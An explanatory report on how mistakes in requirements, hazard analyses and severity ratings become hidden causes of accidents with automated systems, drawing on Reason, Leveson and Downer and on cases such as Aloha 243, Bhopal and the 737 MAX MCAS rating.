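# Errors in requirements and hazard analyses as hidden causes of accidents with automated systems

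## What is an upstream analytic error, and how does it stay hidden?

An upstream analytic error is a mistake in a requirement, a hazard analysis or a safety assessment that someone makes before a system enters service. Accidents that begin this way can look odd afterwards because no component failed. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a case in which some Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles and one pilot, in a planned test, aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the selected one was in a poor position to fire. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. The pilot had followed orders, and the software ran as its designers intended.

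In an automated system, such as an autopilot or a self-driving car, software or control logic takes actions that a person would otherwise take. Before the system goes into service, engineers carry out a hazard analysis, which is a systematic search for the ways it could cause harm, and decide which safeguards it needs. These safeguards, or barriers, include alarms, interlocks and trained operators. If the analysis is wrong, the people who build, test and operate the system can all do their jobs properly and still carry the mistake forward.

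Counts of how often this happens are old and cover few incidents. *Out of control* (2003), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, kept its analysis of control-system incidents unchanged from the 1995 edition. According to a trade-press summary, FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of 34 incidents, or about 15, while operation and maintenance accounted for 15%. These are case studies from an awareness booklet, so they cannot give a rate for industry at large. The psychologist James Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, cites a similar result from the nuclear industry. An analysis of 180 event reports from American and foreign plants traced 33% of root causes to deficient design and only about 8% to the operators.

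### From intended use to approval

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out the chain of work step by step for makers of transport aeroplanes. The maker begins with the system's intended use, including its functions, its boundaries and the conditions it will meet. An error can enter at this first step. In another of Leveson and Thomas's cases, a car-hire company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars parked on a ferry move this way, so the device disabled the hire cars on board, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

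The maker then does the hazard analysis, going through the functions and asking what would happen if each were lost or went wrong. The later steps work from the resulting list of hazards, so a hazard missed here may get no further attention. The FAA acknowledges that a complete list depends on experienced engineering judgment.

Each hazard on the list then gets a severity class, and the class sets how rare the failure must be.

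| Severity class | Effect of the failure | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; crew copes easily | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in crew workload | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin; crew may not cope; a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in a billion, and no single failure may cause it |

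The figure of one in a billion also rests on assumptions. According to the FAA, British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave a limit of one system-caused accident per 10 million hours. They later assumed that an aeroplane has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, allowing each one occurrence per billion hours. The FAA keeps the number because the service record has been acceptable, but warns that meeting it is not enough if experience shows that the failure can occur.

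Carmakers classify hazards in a similar way under the safety standard ISO 26262. In an early step called Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA), they assign each hazard a class from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest, or the label QM, which means that no special safety requirements apply. The class depends partly on controllability, which is how likely the driver or others at risk are to avoid harm once a fault occurs. In both industries, a guess about human behaviour can lower the class.

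Engineers use the hazard and its class to write requirements, which state what the system must do. They can omit a requirement or get one wrong. Designers turn the requirements into hardware and code, and sometimes add behaviour of their own. The FAA wants the hazard assessment updated as the design develops. Without that update, the analysts may never learn of a feature like the missile substitution. Testers then check the product, and the maker submits its analysis for approval. In some industries the submission is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A reviewer may well question a doubtful number in the submission, but if a hazard was left out, there is no entry to question.

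A safety analysis that was sound when an aeroplane was approved can be wrong once the aeroplane is modified. When a manufacturer makes such a change, the FAA asks at least for an assessment of how it affects the original analysis, and the outcome can be a simple statement that the original analysis still applies.

### What the methods produce

A functional hazard assessment (FHA) produces the list just described, which gives the ways each function can fail and a severity class for each failure. Analysts do it early, before they know much about the parts.

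A fault tree traces one unwanted event down to its causes, joining them with AND and OR. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) reproduces an early one from Bell Laboratories, where engineers invented the method in 1961. In this tree, a hot-water tank ruptures if its relief valve fails to open AND the heat stays on. The heat stays on if the temperature device fails OR the controller fails OR the gas valve fails to close. Analysts use the tree to find the smallest combinations of failures that cause the event, which here are the relief valve plus any one of the other three. If they know the failure rates, they can also calculate the event's probability. If each of the four parts had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year, and the failures were independent, the chance of rupture would be about 1/1,000 × 3/1,000,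 or three in a million.

That sum includes only the causes written in the boxes. Suppose an engineer had specified a relief valve that opens at a higher pressure than the tank can bear. The tank would burst even though the valve met its specification and no component had failed. Thomas also found omissions in trees for actual aviation systems. One tree, for a collision-avoidance system, included cases where no conflict alert appears or the controller takes the alert for a false alarm, but left out the case where the alert appears and the controller doesn't notice it. The method has no check for completeness, because analysts have to think of the causes themselves and use the tree only to record them.

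In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts work in the opposite direction, starting with how each component could fail and tabulating the effects on the whole system. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they list the causes and consequences of deviations, such as too much flow in a pipe or flow in the wrong direction. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is based on an accident model called STAMP, produces a list of unsafe control actions and the scenarios that could lead to them. For an automatic train door, it is unsafe to open while the train is moving or to stay closed in a fire, and either can happen without a broken part. Leveson and Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook, report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found and many more. Even a longer list, however, depends on what the analysts know about the system.

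### Why the tests pass

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether the system meets its requirements, from validation, which checks whether the requirements are right. NASA describes verification as showing that the product was "done right" and validation as showing that it is the "right product". Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) explain that the distinction also applies to the requirements themselves, since a requirement can be complete and well written and still fail to represent what the customer needs.

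The chapter *Control* in *What Went Wrong?*, a book on accidents in industrial plants, describes an alarm that worked as designed but did not serve its purpose. A plant used its water supply for firefighting, and a low-pressure alarm was meant to alert staff when they needed an alternative supply. Someone shut off the water by mistake, but pressure remained trapped in the closed line, so the alarm did not sound. The designers wanted to know whether water was available, but the alarm measured only pressure. Suppose the requirement read "the alarm shall sound when pressure falls below the limit". In an acceptance test, the tester would lower the pressure, hear the alarm and record a pass. Repeating the test would give the same result, because the expected result comes from the same requirement as the design. To find the fault, someone would have had to go back to the alarm's purpose and ask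 for a trial with the valve shut.

Requirements and test plans can share a gap in the same way. According to NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001), neither the lander's software requirements nor its test plans called for a check against brief false signals from the touchdown sensors, although unfolding the legs was known to cause them.

Engineers can test a simple system exhaustively, and the FAA still accepts this method. A complex system has too many states to test, or nobody can list them all, so the FAA relies on development assurance, a disciplined process for finding errors in requirements, design and implementation. The severity class determines how rigorous that process must be. If the class is too low, engineers search less rigorously for errors, including the mistake in the classification.

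Brazendale (1995) contrasts random hardware faults, which come from wear and tear, with systematic faults, which come from mistakes in specification and design and cause trouble only under a particular combination of inputs and conditions. Unlike a worn pump, which eventually fails wherever it is used, a wrong requirement can cause no trouble through years of ordinary service until that combination occurs. The FAA similarly distinguishes a failure, where a part stops working as intended, from an error, such as a mistake in a requirement, which may cause failures but is not itself one. Component failure rates don't measure how likely it is that an engineer misunderstood the problem.

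Human responses have no reliable error rate either, and the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew errors. If specialists judge that the crew will recognise a warning and that responding will not overload them, the analysis may count the response as successful. The specialists may need to confirm their judgment in a simulator or in flight, but the calculation then makes no allowance for the chance that they are wrong.

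### Active failures and latent conditions

Reason distinguishes active failures from latent conditions. An active failure is an error or violation by someone in direct contact with the system that has an immediate effect, such as a pilot pulling the wrong lever or a nurse entering the wrong dose. A latent condition is a weakness in the system that has no visible effect until circumstances trigger it. In 1990 Reason called these weaknesses "latent failures" and named designers and regulators among the people likely to create them. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, used the term "latent conditions" instead and wrote that the decisions behind them "may be mistaken, but they need not be". Understaffing, for example, can be a latent condition even if nobody miscalculated. An upstream analytic error is thus one of several sources of latent conditions.

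Aviation engineers use a similar phrase more narrowly. For the FAA, a latent failure is one that nobody detects when it occurs, such as a backup pump that failed three flights ago. Inspection can find the failed pump, but if the analysis wrongly judged a backup pump unnecessary, inspection will not reveal the omission, because the aeroplane matches its drawings.

### Four kinds of error

Upstream errors fall into four kinds. In the first, the analysis omits a way in which the system can do harm, as may have happened with the substituted missile. In the second, the analysts know the hazard, but the requirement meant to control it is wrong or missing, as with the alarm that measured pressure. The third is a wrong assumption about people or the environment. The anti-theft device relied on a wrong assumption about the environment, and a wrong assumption about pilots contributed to the Boeing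 737 MAX crashes.

The fourth kind of error is a wrong estimate of severity or probability. In another case from Leveson and Thomas, a manufacturer of aircraft lithium-ion batteries calculated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The kinds overlap, since a wrong assumption about the crew often produces a wrong severity estimate. Classifying a case by its earliest mistake is usually clearest.

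### A worked example

Suppose a new airliner automatically pumps fuel between its wing tanks to keep the two sides level. The example is invented, but the FAA rules it uses are real. If a level sensor sticks, the system keeps pumping fuel into one wing. The autopilot holds the wings level against the growing weight until it reaches its limit and disconnects, and the aeroplane then rolls too fast for most pilots to recover. This hazard is catastrophic, but the analysts give it the less severe rating of major because they assume the pilot is flying by hand and will feel the heavy wing within a minute or two and switch off the pump.

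The second sensor is the first safeguard to be dropped. If the hazard were rated catastrophic, no single failure could be allowed to cause the roll, so the designers would need another, independent sensor. For a major hazard, they can use one sensor if it is reliable enough. This one sticks five times in a million flight hours, which is half the rate allowed for a major hazard but 5,000 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic one. In a fleet of 500 aeroplanes each flying 3,000 hours a year, seven or eight sensors would stick every year.

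Omitting the second sensor also removes a test. Two sensors would have brought a requirement to detect disagreement between them, and a tester would have fed in two different readings to see what happened. The FAA also expects a detailed safety analysis for nearly every hazardous or catastrophic condition, but for a major condition in a system much like its predecessors, a design appraisal and a good service record are usually enough. So nobody puts pilots in a simulator with a stuck sensor and the autopilot on, a test that would have shown that the rating was wrong.

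US rules require a system to tell the crew about unsafe operating conditions. The FAA counts a condition as unsafe if, left undetected, it would significantly contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome. According to the analysis, this condition would not, so the rule does not require an alarm for it. The system also has no second reading that an alarm could compare with the first.

Under the FAA's guidance, analysts who count on the crew to act should also consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all. The analysts here do consider this, but they still assume that the slow pilot is flying by hand, which is the assumption this check was supposed to test. They therefore conclude that the aeroplane would become tiring to fly.

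Three teams have left out three barriers, perhaps months apart, and each decision is correct given the rating. The mistaken rating is a common-cause error, one mistake that defeats several barriers at once. Some years later, a sensor sticks at night with the autopilot on. When the autopilot disconnects, the startled pilot turns the controls the wrong way. The flight recorder captures this active failure, but the rating that led the teams to leave out the sensor, the test and the alarm is in a table that the analysts finished before the aeroplane first flew.

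## How do accident models account for errors made years earlier?

An accident investigator usually starts at the wreckage and works backwards. The investigator's accident model, a general account of how accidents happen, partly determines how far back the search goes. In the invented case of the fuel-pumping airliner, one model would lead an investigator to the pilot who turned the controls the wrong way, and another to the table of severity ratings. The choice of model also matters before an accident, because a hazard analysis requires some idea of how harm arises.

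### Latent failures and Swiss cheese

Reason based his 1990 argument on disasters of the previous decade, including the Chernobyl reactor explosion, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise at Zeebrugge. Each disaster had several causes, all of them necessary, and many had been in the system long before anyone could see an accident coming. The last cause was often a local trigger, such as the unusually cold night before Challenger's launch.

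He compared latent failures to "resident pathogens", germs that a body can carry without falling ill until some outside stress occurs. He argued that nobody can foresee every trigger, but people with access to a system and knowledge of it can look for its pathogens beforehand. The more pathogens a system has, the more likely an accident becomes. Safety specialists would therefore do better to look for latent failures than to try to stop each unsafe act, since unsafe acts are mostly unforeseeable and "occasionally quite bizarre".

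Reason's diagram showed five planes in a row. The first was the decision makers, among whom he included the system's architects as well as its senior executives. Behind them were line management, the preconditions for safe work (sound equipment, skilled people), the work itself and the defences. The effects of a bad decision on the first plane could pass through the others. In later versions the planes became slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a barrier, each hole is a weakness in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The model explains how a system full of weaknesses can run for years without harm, and it discourages investigators from looking no further than the last person to touch the controls.

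The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2020) argues in *Safety III* that the Swiss cheese model shows the same chain of failure events that engineers had long drawn as boxes or falling dominoes. In her view, it puts the same emphasis on unsafe acts and seems to leave out design errors. Her criticism fits the diagram better than it fits James Reason's 1990 paper, which lists designers first among the people likely to create latent failures.

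In the same paper, Reason distinguished failure types from failure tokens, which suits upstream analytic errors better than the Swiss cheese model does. Deficient training is a type, and it can produce many different tokens, such as a worker who misjudges a hazard or one who doesn't understand the system. Correcting the type could remove a whole class of tokens. The wrong severity rating on the invented airliner was a type in this sense, and its tokens were the missing sensor, the missing test and the missing alarm. A Swiss cheese diagram of the same accident would show these as holes in three separate slices, without their common cause.

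### What a shared error does to the arithmetic

Suppose three barriers stand between a hazard and an accident, and each fails on 1 occasion in 100. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million. Now suppose that the designers of all three relied on the same hazard analysis, and that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is wrong in a way that defeats every one of them. The chance of joint failure becomes

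0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.001001,

or about 1 in 1,000. That is a thousand times the first figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared error.

The usual remedies do little about this:

| Arrangement | Chance that all barriers fail |
|---|---|
| Three independent barriers, no shared error | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three barriers resting on one analysis | About 1 in 1,000 |
| The same, with each barrier made ten times more reliable | About 1 in 1,000 |
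| The same three, plus a fourth barrier from the same analysis | About 1 in 1,000 |
| The same three, plus a fourth barrier from a separate analysis | About 1 in 100,000 |

Only the last change helps much, because the fourth barrier can still work when the shared analysis is wrong. A duplicate with the same mistake adds almost no protection. On the Ariane 5 rocket, for example, the main and backup computers shut down for the same reason.

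These numbers are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. The shared error would matter no more than coincidence only if the chance that the analysis is wrong were below one in a million, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could demonstrate that about a piece of human reasoning.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is also an average over two situations. The barriers fail together once in a million occasions if the analysis is right, but every time the hazard arises if it is wrong. On these figures, after one joint failure the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that the shared error caused it and not bad luck, so the barriers will probably fail together again the next time the hazard arises.

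Leveson (2011) makes this objection to Reason directly in *Engineering a Safer World*. Reason had written that the chance of an accident finding loopholes in all the defences at once was "very small indeed", which Leveson takes to assume that the loopholes are independent. One of her counterexamples is a US Air Force system with a relief valve to protect against excess pressure and a second valve in case the first failed. The operator commanded the first valve to open and the indicator lights came on, but the valve had not moved. The lights showed only that power had reached it. The operator saw no need for the backup, and the system exploded. In an extensive risk assessment, analysts had correctly judged that both valves were unlikely to fail at the same time, but they had not considered that the backup was useless unless the operator knew it was needed.

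The leak at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984 killed at least 2,000 people by conservative estimates. The plant had a refrigeration unit, a gas scrubber, a flare tower and a water curtain, and none of them contained the gas. Managers under pressure to cut costs had switched off the refrigeration and halved the operating and maintenance staff, and some of the equipment could never have coped with a release of this size. The water curtain reached only 40 to 50 feet, too low for gas leaving a stack at 108 feet. Anyone who multiplied the four systems' separate failure rates, without accounting for these problems, would have concluded that the accident was a freak event.

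The Titanic was going too fast and carried too few lifeboats, and its crew kept a poor watch for icebergs and held no lifeboat drills. Leveson thinks that mistakes in earlier engineering analyses, which had led people to believe the ship was unsinkable, probably contributed to all of these problems.

Reliability engineers look for common causes of failure, such as a power supply that two pumps share. A wrong analysis is harder to include in their models because it has no failure rate.

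### Accidents with no broken part

In 2004, Leveson set out STAMP, an alternative to the chain of events and the model behind the STPA method. Its basic unit is the safety constraint, a limit that the system's behaviour must respect. In this model, an accident happens when the system's controls fail to enforce such a constraint, whether or not anything breaks.

Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* gives her standard example, an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the software should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as its requirements specified. But the catalyst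 had just gone in, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. An investigator looking for a failed component would have found, at most, a gearbox low on oil.

Leveson says a controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of how the process works and feedback about its current state. She applies this to software and human operators, and also to managers, companies, regulators and legislators, who each set limits for the level below and need reports back from it. Her diagram shows one hierarchy for developing a system and another for operating it. Developers should tell operators what their safety analysis assumed about the conditions of use, and operators should report back when their experience differs from those assumptions.

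STAMP can account for an error made years earlier. On the hypothetical airliner, seven or eight fuel sensors stick every year. An investigator using STAMP would ask why the original severity rating was wrong and why no report of a stuck sensor reached someone who could have reopened it. The Swiss cheese model has no obvious place for the second question because it includes no feedback from the last slice to the first.

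STAMP is still subject to hindsight, however. Leveson derives the constraint that was missing from the reactor only after the accident. It requires water to be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst starts to flow, so the software must open the water valve first. This sounds obvious now, but it is slightly imprecise, because some water was already flowing during the accident and a safe rule would have to state how much is enough. Even a requirement written with full knowledge of the accident can leave a gap like this, so it is easy to see how the original engineers left a larger one. STAMP is also so broad that almost any accident can count as a case of inadequate control, which leaves the investigator to decide which of many inadequate controls mattered most.

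### When the mistaken belief was reasonable

Reason and Leveson both hope that better methods will find these errors in time, but the sociologist John Downer argues in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) that some will escape any method. He proposes a category of "epistemic accidents", which happen because engineers held a logical, well-supported belief that was false. Most research on disasters assumes instead that somebody missed warnings.

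His main case is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. In April 1988, an 18-foot strip of fuselage tore off this Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet as it flew between Hawaiian islands. The pilots landed the plane, but a flight attendant had been swept out and killed, and 65 people were injured.

Boeing's engineers had expected cracks and provided two barriers against them. Cracks were supposed to grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them. If the inspectors missed one, metal straps dividing the skin into small panels would stop the tear and let a flap open, releasing the cabin pressure safely. The design allowed for a tear of up to 40 inches, the engineers' estimate of the damage from a broken engine blade. On Flight 243, tiny cracks around a row of neighbouring rivets abruptly joined into one crack longer than 40 inches, which inspectors could not have found in time and the straps could not stop. Both barriers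 relied on the same mistaken understanding of how cracks grow, so the mistake was also a common-cause error.

Boeing had tested that understanding. Its engineers drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as they had predicted. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the aircraft's design life, and no major cracks appeared. But that section was new, its metal sheets were properly glued together and the laboratory was dry. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and had spent its time in warm, salty air, which had crept between badly glued sheets and corroded them. The test designers, like the fuselage designers, had left out age, salt and poor glue because they did not think these would make such a difference.

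Downer's later chapter, *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019), gives a general reason why more testing cannot close this gap. A test has to reproduce every feature of the world that matters to the result, but there is no limit to the features that might matter, and testers can control only some of them. They need a theory to choose which ones, and that theory may be wrong. Downer finds the same pattern in the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. The plant's flood defences performed as designed, but the designers had underestimated the largest possible earthquake and hence the largest tsunami. The regulators' models used the same estimate, so their check could not reveal the mistake.

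Downer contrasts these cases with what the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents", in which trivial faults, such as a stuck valve and a hidden warning light, combine in a way too unlikely for anyone to have predicted. Perrow's example is the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979. Investigators learn little from such an accident because the exact combination will probably never recur. A false belief, however, will go on causing accidents until someone corrects it. In 1954 a de Havilland Comet airliner broke up and fell into the sea, and investigators could not work out why. Four months later another Comet was lost, and engineers then traced both accidents to fatigue cracks that started at the corners of the square windows. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

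Downer attributes much of the safety of modern airliners to this kind of learning, over tens of millions of flights in aircraft of much the same design. If he is right, engineers working on a radically new system cannot expect to match that record through analysis and testing alone.

The category could excuse too much, though. Downer holds that Fukushima's design reflected the best seismology of its time, but concedes that it may have been outdated by the time of the accident. Before Flight 243, the industry had long known that some early 737s had manufacturing flaws that led to skin cracks, so it is reasonable to ask why nobody tested a fuselage with those flaws. The official investigators blamed the airline's maintenance programme, which the airline said was compliant and typical. A reasonable belief can also become unreasonable when new evidence arrives and nobody revisits the analysis.

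Reason wrote in 1990 that his comparison of latent failures to pathogens would be worthless if people could identify such failures only after a particular accident in a particular system. He thought that general signs of an unhealthy system would turn out to exist. Downer's cases suggest that at least some analytic errors give no such sign, since engineers at a well-run company can hold a false belief about metal fatigue as easily as those at a badly run one.

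### The dispute over root causes

Leveson regards any starting point chosen for an accident as arbitrary, even a faulty analysis, because an investigator can always go back one more step. In practice, she writes, investigators stop when they reach something familiar, a departure from a rule, something they know how to fix, or something politically acceptable to blame. They also stop when they run out of information, often at a person, because it is hard to trace causes back through someone's mind.

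The 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, shows how many ways a single error can be explained. A pilot who had asked to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo typed "R" into the flight computer. The approach chart identified Rozo by that letter, but the computer selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven plausible explanations for the error. The pilot didn't check the new course, and the captain skipped the usual verification by the other pilot. The chart and the computer used different names. The computer didn't warn that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest. The airline hadn't trained its crews about duplicate names, the company that supplied the charts and data hadn't told airlines about the differences, and no worldwide standard existed. The official report named four causes,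 all failings of the crew, but a jury later assigned 25% of the responsibility to two companies that had supplied the computer system and its data.

Leveson and Turner (1993) wrote in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that attributing an accident to a single cause is "usually a serious mistake." Doing so can hide earlier errors in particular. When Leveson reviewed recent aerospace accidents involving software, she found that most of the reports stopped at assigning blame, usually to the operators, without explaining why someone had made an error in the software requirements or why nobody had caught it.

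The practical reply to Leveson is that investigators have limited time, must stop somewhere, and can choose a stopping point because it is useful. A draft NASA guideline that she cites defines the root cause as the first act or omission in the chain that policy, practice or procedure could have controlled systematically. By that standard, an error in analysis is often a good place to stop, because an organisation can change how it does analyses more easily than it can prevent pilots from being startled.

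Leveson's cases show that what people label the cause of an accident can affect what gets fixed. In 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 airliner opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables, but the pilot managed to land. Investigators and a subcontractor's engineers recommended design changes. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, instead blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and made only a change to stop handlers forcing it. In 1974 the same thing happened to a full DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died. The flight-control computers of the Airbus A300 had also contributed to earlier incidents, but because nobody had labelled them a "cause", a modification to them was recommended and not mandatory. China Airlines put it off, and 264 people died in a crash at Nagoya in 1994.

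Leveson takes these cases as a reason to record every factor. They are equally a reason to list design and analysis errors among the official causes, because manufacturers and regulators act on the causes listed in reports. The two positions are compatible as long as nobody treats the analysis error as the only cause. For example, after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, while federal investigators also faulted the company.

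The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, whom Leveson quotes, also objects that if one root cause had been absent, another would have set off the accident at some other time. This is convincing for triggers. The Bhopal plant was in such poor condition that a different mistake would probably have done the same harm as the badly isolated pipe blamed in the official account. The objection is less convincing for an error shared by several barriers, because correcting that error repairs all of them. Even so, something led the analysts to make the error, perhaps a tight schedule or a missing specialist, and an investigator who stops at the analysis will leave those conditions in place for the next project.

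Judgements of upstream errors are also especially prone to hindsight bias. The inquiry into the 1988 Clapham Junction rail crash in Britain warned that hindsight can make nearly anything people do or decide seem foolish. People who know the outcome overestimate how likely it was and how clearly the evidence pointed to it. A large hazard analysis may contain hundreds of assumptions, but after an accident people focus on the one that failed. A fairer reader would ask what the analysts knew when they wrote it, and how many other assumptions in the analysis had equally weak support but caused no trouble. If there were many, the fault lies more in how the organisation checks its assumptions than in the one that failed.

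### Counting the causes

Disagreement about how far back to trace causes makes the available counts hard to interpret. In the British collection of 34 control-system incidents, specification accounted for 44%. FMLink attributes another 15% to design and implementation, 6% to installation and commissioning, and 20% to changes after commissioning. Specification, design and installation together account for 65%, all built in before operation began. Including later changes, many of which would have needed their own safety analysis, brings the total to 85%. The upstream share could therefore be anything from 44% to 85%, depending on which categories are counted, and each incident shifts the result by about three percentage points. These percentages also leave out the secondary causes that the booklet lists for 22 of the incidents.

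The nuclear figures that Reason cites depend just as much on how causes are classified. The reports date from 1983 and 1984 and yielded 387 root causes, or about two per event. Of these causes, 33% were design deficiencies and 52% were "human performance problems". The largest group of human performance problems, at 43%, was deficient procedures or documentation, which are also mistakes that someone made on paper beforehand. Counting these with the design deficiencies raises the upstream share to about 55%. The 8% that Reason attributes to operators appears to cover only failure to follow procedures, which would leave out causes such as lack of knowledge or training.

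In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz examined 209 software errors, 87 from the Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo, all with potentially significant or catastrophic effects. They arose most often because the written requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed, or because someone had misunderstood how the software connected with the rest of the system. This supports the view that requirements are a major source of dangerous software errors. But engineers found all 209 during integration and system testing, before the spacecraft were in service, and the errors that testing misses and that go on to cause accidents may be of a different kind.

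In a later paper, *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski studied the requirements that engineers changed because something had gone wrong in flight on seven spacecraft. They were surprised to find that the old requirement had rarely been incorrect. Most of the changes were new requirements to handle rare events or compensate for failed or limited hardware. Whether to call these omissions errors is a matter of judgment. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) concluded that engineers keep discovering requirements for complicated systems after deployment. That conclusion is closer to Downer's view than to the idea that somebody was careless at the start.

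A very different figure, also widely quoted, is that pilots cause 70% to 80% of aircraft accidents. Leveson observes that the less investigators know about an accident, the more likely they are to attribute it to the operator. A count of upstream errors may therefore be low because the investigations were shallow, or high because the cases were chosen to teach engineers about specifications.

None of these studies gives a general rate, because none starts from a known number of analyses. Knowing that 44% of a set of incidents began with a bad specification is not enough to work out what share of all specifications are bad, or how likely a bad one is to hurt someone. To measure those rates, researchers would have to follow a large group of safety analyses through years of service and count both harmful and harmless errors. Without such a study, the 1 in 1,000 chance of a shared error in the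 calculation above is only a guess.

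## How did a wrong assumption about pilots lead to the 737 MAX crashes?

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed shortly after take-off. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Years earlier, Boeing's engineers had considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not. They rated the hazard "major", two classes below catastrophic, because they expected pilots to recognise and correct the problem within seconds.

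### What MCAS did and why Boeing added it

The MAX is an updated version of the 737 Next Generation, with larger engines in reshaped housings. During preliminary design, Boeing found that the new engines tended to lift the nose at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Certification rules do not allow the pilot's controls to become lighter as a stall approaches. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Boeing also had a commercial reason for doing this. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on Lion Air 610, it needed the MAX to handle enough like its predecessor that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

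MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots trim the aircraft by adjusting the stabiliser's angle with switches on the control wheel, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If the sensor showed an angle of attack above a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to bring the nose down, and moved it back once the angle fell. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again.

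At first MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, out of 4.2 degrees available in the nose-down direction. Flight tests then showed that the aeroplane needed a larger correction near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing decided to revise MCAS for those conditions, and the low-speed limit became 2.5 degrees. KNKT gives the movement after three seconds as 0.81 degrees, or 0.27 degrees per second, which is enough to work out what the change meant for a pilot:

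| | Original limit | Revised low-speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Movement in one activation | 0.6° | 2.5° |
| Time to complete it | About 2 seconds | About 9 seconds |
| Uncorrected activations needed to use up all 4.2° | 7 | 2 |

If a pilot took three seconds to respond, the original MCAS would already have stopped moving the stabilizer, but the revised version would have had two-thirds of the movement still to make. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, described this as a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one.

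### How the hazard came to be "major"

Boeing's functional hazard assessment did include an unwanted MCAS activation, so nobody had forgotten the hazard. The rating depended on what the pilots would do next. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed the assessment for the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) and listed four of the assumptions behind it:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
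- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot would act immediately to relieve any heavy control force by re-trimming or by changing the aeroplane's configuration or flight conditions.
- Pilots would follow the emergency procedures they had learned by heart.

Boeing used the same assumptions for the flight controls of all its models, and these assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. In its flight test guide, the FAA told manufacturers to assume that a pilot would re-trim immediately, so heavy forces would never last long. Boeing also followed FAA guidance in assuming that the crew would respond within three seconds.

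From these assumptions Boeing concluded that pilots would notice the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the force needed to move the column. Boeing expected that they could hold the nose up with the column alone and then use the trim to relieve the force. If the stabiliser kept moving, they would treat it as a "runaway stabiliser" and turn off the electric trim with two cutout switches. Such an event would add to the crew's workload but leave the aeroplane under control, which roughly matches the definition of a major failure. Boeing rated the same event hazardous, one class higher, in the wider operational envelope, which covers conditions that crews seldom meet.

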